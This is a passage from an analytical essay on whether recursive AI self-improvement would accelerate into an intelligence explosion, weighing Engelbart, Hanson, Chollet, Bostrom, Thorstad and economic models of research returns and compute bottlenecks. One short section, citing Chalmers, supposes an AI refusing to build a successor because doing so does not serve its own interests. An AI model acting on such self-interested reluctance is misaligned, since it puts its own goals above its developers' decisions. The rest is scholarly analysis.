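Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, set out to build a loop of this kind decades before Yudkowsky's talk. Engelbart (1999) recalled in *Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ and Aerospace Industry* that he realised in 1951 that people could work with computers through displays and collaborate in new ways. A few years later he saw that they could also use these abilities to "improve the way we improve", which he called bootstrapping. In the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Call to Action*, he separates an organisation's everyday work from its efforts to improve that work. He recommends that the teams doing the improving use the tools they are developing, so that each advance helps them make the next.

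Programmers have worked like this ever since. They write code in editors that other programmers wrote, and engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. If this is the loop in Yudkowsky's argument, it has been running for more than half a century without accelerating out of control.

The economist Robin Hanson parodied the argument in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), part of his long debate with Yudkowsky (listed in Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*). In the parody, someone discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become better at everything, including improving the theory. After a few rounds, he might rule the world. This sounds silly because nobody expects to find such a theory, and Hanson sees little more reason to expect a powerful general theory of intelligence.

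One answer to Hanson's parody is that different kinds of thinking may share a mechanism, whereas a better cup of tea and a better car do not. The parody has also become less persuasive since 2011, because companies have used broadly the same training methods to improve AI at translation, programming and mathematics. But a general method may still advance through thousands of small, separate discoveries. If so, Hanson's objection is best read as a doubt that any single discovery could set off an explosion, rather than a denial that there is a loop.

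François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, went further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky's response, published by MIRI as *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quotes much of the essay and answers it almost line by line.

Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. He cites a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, and concludes that general intelligence doesn't exist. On this view, nobody can make a mind arbitrarily more intelligent by changing the brain alone, because the body and environment have to develop with it.

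The theorem is the weakest part of his case. As Yudkowsky points out, it gives equal weight to every possible problem, including worlds in which the future has nothing to do with the past. The actual world is full of patterns, and some minds can cope with far more situations in it than others. Humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human players after three days. Human masters, by contrast, learn from other people and a huge record of past games.

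AlphaGo Zero shows that a mind can sometimes get the experience it needs very quickly. But a computer can simulate Go completely, so the program could play millions of games against itself. Chollet's point is much stronger for a mind learning about cells or voters, and AI research lies somewhere in between.

Chollet also argued that self-improving systems are everywhere. Robots help to make better robots, empires use their armies to seize the resources for larger armies, and investors earn money on their earnings. None of these systems has grown explosively, because some other constraint always limits their growth. He claimed that science, the closest comparison to a self-improving AI, progresses at a roughly linear rate.

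Yudkowsky answered that a graph of world economic output refutes the claim that such systems can't grow exponentially. He's right, but the graph doesn't support premise 5 either, because a savings account also grows exponentially. He also objected that we can infer little about the speed of new loops from familiar ones. An atomic bomb contains a positive feedback loop too, in which neutrons release more neutrons, and the existence of slower loops doesn't make it safe. This defeats any argument from "loops are common" to "this loop is harmless", but it doesn't show whether AI is more like the bomb or the savings account.

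In a post on Econlib, another sceptic grants that we can imagine someone smart enough to make himself smarter, and then smarter still, but argues that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. This is a reasonable rule, but we have so far observed only loops in which human brains stayed much the same.

### The mind and its tools

Yudkowsky has long made this last point. He says that learning, writing and computers helped people discover more, but people never redesigned the brain that made the discoveries. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who write that a machine that improves itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving".

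The distinction doesn't matter to the quality of the next generation of technology. If two engineers produce equally good designs in the same time, one because she is brilliant and the other because she has excellent software, the technology that follows will be just as good either way. Engelbart's 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, gives the results of an experiment in which he made people less capable by tying a brick to their pencil. This didn't harm their brains, but anyone working out a long argument with that pencil would get less done.

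The distinction does matter once the tools are very good. A human still has to decide what to calculate, as in Jones's example of the matrix, so a faster calculator eventually adds almost nothing. The unchanged brain is then the bottleneck, and only something that speeds up the deciding can help.

Chollet denied that brains were ever a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. By the formula in the previous section, thinking would then have to be about 98% of the work, which seems too high for a field where people wait for experiments to finish. He expects the researchers to switch to smaller experiments, which would help somewhat. But even if thinking were only half the work, progress would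 be nearly twice as fast, which is enough to refute Chollet's claim.

The line between mind and tool is much less clear for AI than for people. A company may run a language model inside a program that writes its prompts, checks its answers and saves useful results in files. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that we can draw the system's boundary around the model alone or around the whole arrangement. The machine is the same in both cases, but the saved files are part of the system only in the second.

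Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, looks instead at how much work each improvement takes. He calls a process recursive self-improvement only if each system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement more efficiently. Progress can speed up without this. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people work on a problem and build on each other's results, so advances can come faster even if each one takes more total work.

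This is a better test than asking whether the mind or the tool has changed. Better tools can also speed up the loop, though Yudkowsky is right that an unchanged brain held earlier loops back. A new tool that halves the work of making the next tool speeds up the loop more than a slightly cleverer mind does. A company that replaces its models every few months may be doing so only by spending more on each one.

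### A successor is enough

Yudkowsky's purest case was an AI that rewrites its own source code. This is a poor description of how AI improves today. A language model's abilities depend on billions of numbers set during training, and programmers can't make it smarter by editing them by hand, so companies train a new model instead. An AI that writes some of the training code or prepares the data helps to build its successor without changing itself.

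This is enough for the loop. Good wrote of machines that design better machines, and in Chalmers's series each system creates the next. Humans have already taken a similar step in a narrow field. The people who built AlphaGo Zero couldn't have beaten it at Go, and they didn't need to alter their own brains to build it. Their success also answers the worry that a mind can't recognise one more capable than itself, because they only had to let the program play and count its wins. Improvement in general intelligence is harder to measure because there is no equally clear score, and a designer with bad tests could easily mistake a worse successor for a better one.

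If improvement relies on successors, someone has to choose to build the next system in every round. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles to an explosion are decisions not to build it. Humans might refuse to build AI+ or prevent others from doing so, and an AI+ might be unwilling to create a successor if it concluded that this wasn't in its interests. An AI that expected its successor to have different goals would have a reason to hesitate.

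### What a loop leaves open

If premises 3 and 4 are true, the loop is closed, which guarantees only that an improvement made today leads to further improvements that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides singularity hypotheses into three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. A closed loop in intelligence provides the quantity and a reason for it to grow, but doesn't establish that the growth will accelerate or cause a discontinuity.

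A loop also needn't be confined to one team or company. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a "local" explosion, which Hanson doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources finds a big innovation in the design of its AI and races ahead. If companies can copy each other's discoveries and buy each other's chips, the loop may run through the whole industry and speed up everyone in it together.

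We also can't judge a loop's strength by how long each round takes. A loop through embryo selection could get stronger with every generation and still take centuries to change much, while a software loop could complete a round every three months and still fade if each gain were much smaller than the last.

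## When does a feedback loop accelerate?

Suppose engineers improve an AI by 10 units, and the better AI helps them make a second improvement, which helps with a third, and so on. Each round adds r times as much as the round before, so the total gain is

10 + 10r + 10r² + 10r³ + …

If r is below 1, the total never exceeds 10/(1 − r). With r = 0.5 it approaches 20, and with r = 0.9 it approaches 100. With r = 1, every round adds another 10, so the total keeps growing at a steady pace. With r = 1.1, it grows without limit, reaching about 159 after ten rounds and about 11,600 after fifty.

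Premises 1 to 4 can be true in all four cases, because they require only that each improvement helps to produce another. If every round takes equally long, premise 5 is true only if r is above 1, and the other premises don't guarantee that.

EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that could rewrite some of its own rules of thumb, had a loop with a low r. According to the website *intelligence explosion*, the rewritten rules worked noticeably better and made a few more changes to themselves, but then the process stalled. The website attributes this to the program being far less capable than the humans who wrote it. That's plausible, and it suggests that r depends on how capable a system already is.

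### The pen and the microphone

Yudkowsky compared the loop to a pen balanced on one end, which falls because any tilt gives gravity more leverage to tilt it further. This comparison assumes that the loop is strong from the start. A microphone near its own loudspeaker is a better comparison because its loop can either die out or accelerate. Some of the loudspeaker's sound re-enters the microphone at any volume, but at low volume each echo is weaker than the last and soon dies away. Above a certain volume, each echo is louder than the last, and the sound builds to a howl.

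The pen also helps explain why Yudkowsky thought that improving intelligence "even a little" would be enough. If r is fixed, the size of the first improvement doesn't affect whether the loop accelerates. With r at 1.1, a first improvement of 1 unit grows without limit, just as one of 10 does, although it needs about 24 more rounds to get equally far. With r at 0.5, a first improvement of 1 unit leads to a total of 2, and one of 1,000 leads to a total of 2,000.

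The size of the first improvement does matter if r rises with capability. Minds slightly smarter than ours might find a few improvements and then get stuck, while much smarter minds might find improvements that keep building on each other. The first technology to enhance intelligence would then have to get past a threshold, which fits "significantly" in Yudkowsky's MIRI post better than it fits "even a little" in his talk. The talk gives no reason to think that human intelligence is already at a tipping point, as a pen standing on its end is.

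### Rounds that get shorter

Acceleration also depends on how long the rounds take. Suppose each round adds the same 10 units, so r is exactly 1, but takes half as long as the one before. The first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months. Any number of rounds fits into two years, so the total grows past any limit before the second year is over.

A loop can also slow down when r is above 1. If r is 1.1 but each round takes twice as long as the last, starting with a year, the first ten rounds take 1,023 years. If r is 0.5, shorter rounds bring the total close to 20 sooner, but it never passes 20.

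Real rounds can't keep getting shorter forever, because training and testing a new model takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* calculates how this limits growth. Its counterpart to r is a "recursive reproduction number", R, which is the boost that an improvement gives to later research divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. If R is above 1, an extra gain grows over time, but its growth rate can't exceed ln R divided by the length of the development cycle, however fast the research goes. For example, with R = 1.1 and a three-month cycle, an extra gain takes at least 22 months to double.

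### From rounds to a growth rate

Progress in technology is usually more continuous than this. Let A be the level of a technology, starting at 1, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^k

The exponent k measures how strongly the level of the technology affects the speed at which it improves. Dividing both sides by A^k and integrating gives A^(1−k) = 1 + (1 − k)t, except when k = 1. This produces three quite different kinds of growth:

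- For k = 0.5, A = (1 + t/2)².
- For k = 1, A = e^t, which is exponential growth.
- For k = 2, A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

| Level of A | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 2 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4 | 36 |
| k = 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| k = 2 | 2 | 10 | no value | no value |

A savings account has k = 1, and self-sustaining acceleration requires k above 1. If k is constant and above 1, A becomes infinite at t = 1/(k − 1). Even with k = 1.1, this happens at t = 10.

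The dividing line is 1 for both r and k, but it marks different things. Improvement stops if r is below 1, whereas if k is between 0 and 1, improvement continues without limit at a falling percentage rate. With k = 0.5, the technology at first grows by 100% per unit of time, but by t = 10 it grows by only about 17%. By then it is 36 times as good as at the start, and it gains 6 units per unit of time instead of 1. The results differ because only the latest gain produces anything new in the example with rounds, while the whole stock of technology keeps contributing in the equation. Cunningham and colleagues label growth with k below 1 "fizzling out", which could wrongly suggest that progress stops.

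k also determines what happens to a small head start. Suppose someone makes the technology 1% better today than it would otherwise have been. If k = 1, it stays 1% ahead. If k = 2, the lead widens, and if k = 0.5, it shrinks towards zero. The number R in *Recursive Criticality* also describes what happens to a head start. AI can therefore improve quickly even if R is below 1, because people and computers also make progress that doesn't depend on the loop.

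### Effort divided by difficulty

Nick Bostrom expressed the same idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, explains that in his formula, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort people or machines put into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter.

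Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. Suppose the two are proportional. If recalcitrance stays constant, k is 1 and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, k is 0.5. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, k is 2 and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. When Good wrote "unquestionably", he was in effect assuming that recalcitrance won't rise fast enough to cancel the extra effort.

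Bostrom also distinguishes three speeds of takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). We can't use his ratio to predict which to expect without measuring both parts of it, which is hard because intelligence has no natural unit. Suppose a system's score follows the curve for k = 0.5. If we switch to a scale that doubles for every extra point on the old one, the same system's growth is faster than exponential. A claim that intelligence will "accelerate" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scale.

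### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves. By one simple measure, based on the training compute needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

In their basic model, higher efficiency affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. First, existing discoveries may directly make new ones easier or harder to find, even if AI doesn't help with the research. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency changes the flow of new improvements by a%.

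The second loop runs through AI. Suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency makes AI systems c% more capable, and that a 1% rise in capabilities increases the flow of new improvements by b%. A 1% rise in efficiency then increases the flow by b × c%. The elasticities b and c multiply because the output of the first step is the input of the second.

Together, the two effects increase the flow of new improvements by about (a + bc)%. But the percentage growth rate is the flow divided by the existing level of efficiency, which has itself risen by 1%. The growth rate therefore rises only if

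a + bc > 1

This is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when human labour and computing power are held fixed. The sum a + bc plays the same role as k.

Suppose a is 0.4 and b is 0.5. If c is 1, the loop through AI contributes 0.5 and the sum is 0.9, so efficiency keeps rising, but by a shrinking percentage. If c is 1.4, the loop contributes 0.7 and the sum is 1.1, so growth accelerates. By the time efficiency has doubled ten times, the percentage growth rate has halved in the first case and doubled in the second. AI helps research in both cases, which differ only in how much more capable a given gain in efficiency makes the AI.

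The condition is also less sensitive than Bostrom's ratio to how researchers measure capabilities. Squaring every capability score would double c and halve b, leaving their product unchanged. Researchers can therefore estimate the strength of the loop without agreeing on a single correct scale of intelligence, as long as they use the same scale for both steps.

But it may be hard to tell which side of the threshold a real loop is on. Suppose that efficiency starts at 1 and follows the equation for k. At t = 1, it has reached 2.6 if the sum is 0.9 and 2.9 if the sum is 1.1, which are nearly the same given how roughly anyone can measure AI progress. At t = 5, efficiency is 58 in the first case and 1,024 in the second. *Recursive Criticality* also warns that a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress may have other causes, such as more researchers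 or more chips. Whether a benchmark curve is steep or steady is therefore only weak evidence for or against premise 5.

### Acceleration that runs out

The example assumes that a, b and c stay the same, which they probably won't. If researchers run short of something else they need, such as human judgment, data or computing power for experiments, better AI helps less and less, and b falls. The sum may start at 1.1 and drop to 0.9 a few years later, in which case growth accelerates only temporarily.

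Cunningham and colleagues give two further reasons to expect spurts. First, AI may improve only some of the algorithms that a company depends on. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI helps to improve only one. If that process becomes ten times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. If it becomes a thousand times more efficient, the total is still slightly above 50, so overall efficiency can't double until someone also improves the other process. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of time.

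Second, some algorithms are already close to their limits. A kernel is a small program that carries out a model's basic calculations on a chip. If kernels use 50% of a chip's capacity, they can improve by at most a factor of two, whether a human or a superintelligence writes them. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster. Testing a new model architecture takes more resources, because a design that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The easy gains may therefore come first and make progress look runaway, but progress then slows as companies use them up.

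*Recursive Criticality* models a similar pattern. In the simplest version of its model, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. The loop may amplify itself for a while, but close to the limit the difficulty rises faster than the help from AI, and R falls below 1. A new scientific idea could raise the limit and let the loop amplify itself again. Similarly, a howling microphone stops getting louder once the amplifier reaches full power.

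A temporary spurt can still be large. If r were 1.1 for fifty rounds and then dropped to zero, the first 10 units would still have grown to about 11,600. Good's version of the intelligence explosion requires machines to leave human intelligence far behind, and they could do so in a spurt that later died out. How far the spurt goes therefore matters more for this version than whether the acceleration could continue forever. In their note for METR, two of the paper's economists say they don't find the evidence for any of the suggested bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

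The percentage growth rate can also rise forever while efficiency stays finite at every date, if the sum a + bc stays above 1 but gradually falls towards it. This acceleration would be self-sustaining, but it wouldn't be an intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' mathematical sense.

### Better at AI research, but at what else?

The condition includes only capabilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that are useful in the rest of the economy. An AI could keep getting better at making AI training more efficient without getting much better at running a hospital or persuading a parliament.

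Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each gain in efficiency improves them, and on whether that effect changes. Suppose the sum for efficiency is 1.1, so efficiency is accelerating. A 1% rise in efficiency at first improves broad capabilities by 0.5%, but this figure shrinks by 0.2% of its value for every 1% that efficiency rises. Subtracting 0.2 from 1.1 leaves 0.9, which is below 1, so the percentage growth rate of broad capabilities falls even though the growth rate of efficiency rises.

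AI progress might accelerate in programming, mathematics and other subjects where a computer can check the answers, but stay gradual elsewhere. This could happen if AI needs data for practical work that it doesn't need for optimising code. A program can try thousands of versions of an algorithm and measure which runs fastest, but a doctor can't try thousands of treatments on the same patient.

The two kinds of capability are probably not this separate. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that lets AI learn from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either discovery could suddenly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

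The distinction resembles the one between book smarts and intelligence in the broad sense. Yudkowsky's claim about acceleration is about intelligence in the broad sense, but a much smaller set of abilities can meet the condition. So even good evidence that AI research has started to accelerate wouldn't show that AI will soon surpass humans at everything.

### When AI pays for its own chips

The discussion so far has assumed that computing power stays fixed. But a company with more capable AI can earn more money and spend it on chips and data, which make its AI more capable still. It can use the chips to train larger models, run more experiments or run more copies of an AI researcher. Cunningham and colleagues say such loops evidently already operate within individual companies. They could also operate through the whole economy, if AI raised economic output and some of the extra output went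 into computing.

These loops make the condition easier to meet. If a is 0.4, the loop through AI research has to contribute more than 0.6 to cause acceleration by itself. If it contributes only 0.5, the economic loops in the extended model can make up the difference. Some of the economic loops don't need better algorithms, because a company can also make its AI more capable by training it with more chips.

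Feedback loops that run through revenue and chip production take longer, because a company has to sell its products before it can spend the revenue, and chip factories take years to build. AI companies currently pay for much of their research with investors' money rather than revenue, so part of the loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn. If investors lost confidence, spending could fall even while the technology kept improving.

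Improvements can also circulate between laboratories. *Recursive Criticality* shows that a group of laboratories can be self-amplifying even if none of them would be alone. For example, each gain at one of two identical laboratories might lead to a further gain 0.6 times as large at the same laboratory and another 0.5 times as large at the other. Improvements at either laboratory would fade out if it were alone. With both, an improvement of 10 units at one laboratory leads to 6 more units there and 5 at the other, a total of 11, and the next round adds 12.1. Someone who measured the loop inside a single laboratory could therefore conclude that it was too weak to accelerate, even though the industry as a whole had already passed the threshold.

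*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole sectors of the economy. Its model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. In each sector, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome these diminishing returns.

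In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity, in the mathematical sense of growth becoming infinite, within six years. It must therefore stop being realistic at some point before then, but it could still be right that growth would speed up dramatically in the preceding years.

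The 5% is the most surprising part of the result because it means most of the economy could still depend on human workers when growth took off. That is hard to reconcile with Jones's view that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, which is far from certain. Jones expects machines to take over the remaining tasks slowly, so he thinks those tasks will hold up growth for a long time. The two sides therefore disagree more about the speed of automation than about the mathematics.

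The simulation also assumes that AI has completely replaced humans in software research, a major step that may take a long time. It is therefore an argument about what would follow from that automation, not a forecast of a singularity six years from now. If a few parts of the research still needed people, the software loop would be weaker than assumed, and the rest of the economy would have to contribute more to make up for it.

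## Do improvements get harder to find?

The feedback loop accelerates only if each improvement increases researchers' ability to find further improvements more than it increases the difficulty of finding them. No AI has yet done all of its own research, so most of the evidence comes from decades of records of human research.

### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, then divided the percentage growth rate by that number to get research productivity.

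Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doubling continued for more than forty years, but by the end it took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity per researcher had fallen by about 94%. They found that research productivity had also declined in every other area they studied, including crop yields and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, they calculated that it had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up that reached a similar conclusion outside the US.

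These declines depend on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on an early version of the paper, questions that choice. Chip density grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a researcher at the end of the period added over 100,000 times as many transistors as one at the start. But percentages are the right measure for premise 5, because self-sustaining acceleration means a rising percentage growth rate.

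A loop could speed up even while research productivity falls. While chip density doubled about 21 times, the number of researchers doubled only about four times, so each doubling of researchers came with about five doublings of density. Economists call this ratio the return to research. The industry needed about 15% more researchers after each doubling of density to keep up the pace. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling of density could have given the industry 100% more of them. Progress would then have sped up, at least until something else ran short.

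The same arithmetic gives a return of roughly a third for the US economy as a whole. At that return, keeping up the pace takes about eight times as much research each time technology doubles. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but only in the US economy as a whole would progress have slowed even if the research force had doubled along with the technology.

### The return to software research

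Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed ways to estimate this return, using a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θA^(−β)I^λ

Here A is the level of a technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the technology advances, and λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. The return to research is λ/β. Suppose AI does all the research, and each 1% gain in efficiency lets a company run 1% more AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, and progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1. This is a special case of the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive.

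Erdil and colleagues studied several technologies, including Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for years. Its efficiency is fairly easy to track, because anyone can check how much less computing power a new version needs to play as well as an old one. Their estimates for software vary, with Stockfish somewhat below 1 and computer vision above 1.

Erdil and colleagues warn that such estimates can be very unreliable. For Stockfish, it isn't clear whether to count only the people who work on leading chess programs or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the smaller group usually grows much faster, which makes the return look lower. Counting only people also leaves out the computers they use for testing, and so gives the people too much credit. Often, they couldn't find any measure of effort that predicted progress significantly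 better than assuming effort made no difference. Research surely makes a difference, but when effort and technology both rise steadily, the data can't show how much.

Measuring the technology is no easier. One dataset shows China's productivity growing by 3.6% a year after 1978, while another shows almost no growth, because they use different figures for economic output. Progress in software is also hard to measure, because a new method may save a lot of computing power on large problems and very little on small ones.

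*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates the return for AI itself at about 1.2. Davidson's later work with Tom Houlden used a range from roughly 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows how much these differences matter when each doubling of efficiency lets a fixed set of chips run twice as many AI researchers.

| Return to research | Researchers needed to keep up the pace after a doubling | What happens to progress |
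|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times as many | slows down |
| 1 | 2 times as many | keeps its pace |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times as many | speeds up slightly |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times as many | speeds up a lot |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of about 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the compute for experiments all triple every year. But other estimates they list for the growth in efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year, for the early training of small models, to tenfold, for all parts of AI development. Changing only that figure gives returns from about 0.4 to 2.1. The growth in research effort is also uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI researchers.

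The evidence is therefore consistent with either answer. A return near 1 gives little reason to be confident in premise 5, but it is much higher than the return for the economy as a whole, so the general record of human research is weak evidence against acceleration in software.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

The table assumes that more AI researchers can keep making progress with the same computers. But AI research also needs computing power to test ideas, so a company with a million brilliant researchers and one chip would make little progress.

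How soon this becomes a problem depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power in research, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, thinking can keep making up for a shortage of compute, but if σ is below 1, fixed compute eventually stops research effort from growing, however much thinking the company adds. Suppose thinking and compute are equally important at first, and AI then multiplies the amount of thinking by 1,000. Research effort rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.58, about 17-fold if it is 0.9, and about twofold if it is 0.5.

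Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If they responded strongly to the change in price, computing power and labor are probably good substitutes. This version of the model produced the estimate of 2.58.

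Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's leading models. Each calculation became cheaper, but the models grew so fast that the cost of one of these experiments rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. In this version, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

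The two versions give opposite answers because they are based on different explanations of the same spending. In the first, companies bought more compute because it had become cheap, while in the second they paid more for it because they needed it.

We can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

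The second estimate is more fragile, because a constant ratio means the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first estimate were right, adding training compute to the analysis shouldn't have changed the result, and it did. This may be partly because they took the shortcut of calculating research compute directly from training compute.

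Better researchers might also need fewer large experiments. If an AI could predict how a method would work in a leading model from a test a thousand times smaller, the company could run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu assume that this skill stays fixed, which is reasonable for the human researchers in their data but less so for an AI that keeps improving.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) looks at research tasks that only humans can do, and leaves compute for training and experiments out of its model. An improvement in AI can let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, or let AI take over more of those tasks. In the model, research needs all its tasks, and doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. If an AI writes excellent code but can't choose good experiments, adding more copies of it would eventually stop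 helping until it learned to choose them.

### Algorithms that need bigger computers

A shortage of compute might also limit which discoveries are useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, looks for the sources of past progress, which an earlier estimate had put at a roughly 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tested important innovations on small models and added published results for others, but together these explained less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the remaining gain that they could explain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the design it replaced grows with the amount of compute.

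If better algorithms mainly help larger models, a company with a fixed number of chips can't assume that progress will continue at past rates. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If efficiency and compute are both 10, capability is 100. Raising efficiency to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because compute is now the smaller number. If compute then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400.

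But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected larger computers every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on the computers they already had. We can't tell from past progress how many such methods exist.

### A hundred copies at once

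Even with enough compute, a hundred researchers rarely make progress a hundred times as fast as one, because some duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for results. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind, which their equation represents with λ. A hundred times as many researchers make progress about 25 times as fast if λ is 0.7, but only about four times as fast if λ is 0.3.

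A loop can still accelerate when λ is low, because the return to research also depends on β. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the return is 1.5, the same as when λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6. But when a company suddenly acquires many AI researchers, the immediate jump in speed depends on λ alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that difficulties with parallel work and coordination could limit progress before the development time of each new model does.

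AI could make this problem worse, because identical copies may duplicate more work than human colleagues do. But a company could also use its chips to run fewer AI researchers at higher speed, which helps when each step depends on the last. Human organisations can't speed up their researchers this way, so we can learn little about its effects from data on adding people.

### Thorstad's case against acceleration

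In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long, including that ideas get harder to find. He argues that such growth is unusual, so anyone who predicts it needs very good evidence. Bottlenecks may hold up the whole process even if most of it becomes much faster, and computers face physical limits. He also points out that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady improvements in performance, for example in chess.

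The evidence from chess is weaker than it seems, because here too, whether progress looks steady or exponential depends on the scale. A lead of 400 rating points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so if a player gains 400 points every decade, his rating rises steadily but his odds of beating his original self grow tenfold each decade.

Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but chips show that this can happen in a field where the return to research is about five. To show that a loop would fade, he would need to compare the growing difficulty with the growing number and ability of the researchers. Bloom and colleagues couldn't make this comparison for AI, because the researchers in their data were human and technology had little effect on their number.

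His points about bottlenecks and physical limits rule out a temporary spurt large enough for Good's version of the intelligence explosion only if the limits are close to the human level, which he would still have to show.

Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. Premise 5 is a claim about the strength of a loop, and estimates that range from well below 1 to well above 1 don't establish it. They do make acceleration a realistic possibility worth taking seriously, but they fall far short of justifying Good's "unquestionably".

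### From ape brains to human brains

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* looks for evidence in evolution instead of research spending. Human brains are roughly three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and they reached that size within a few million years, which is a short time for evolution. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and its size makes childbirth more dangerous, so natural selection should stop favouring larger brains once the benefits no longer outweigh these disadvantages.

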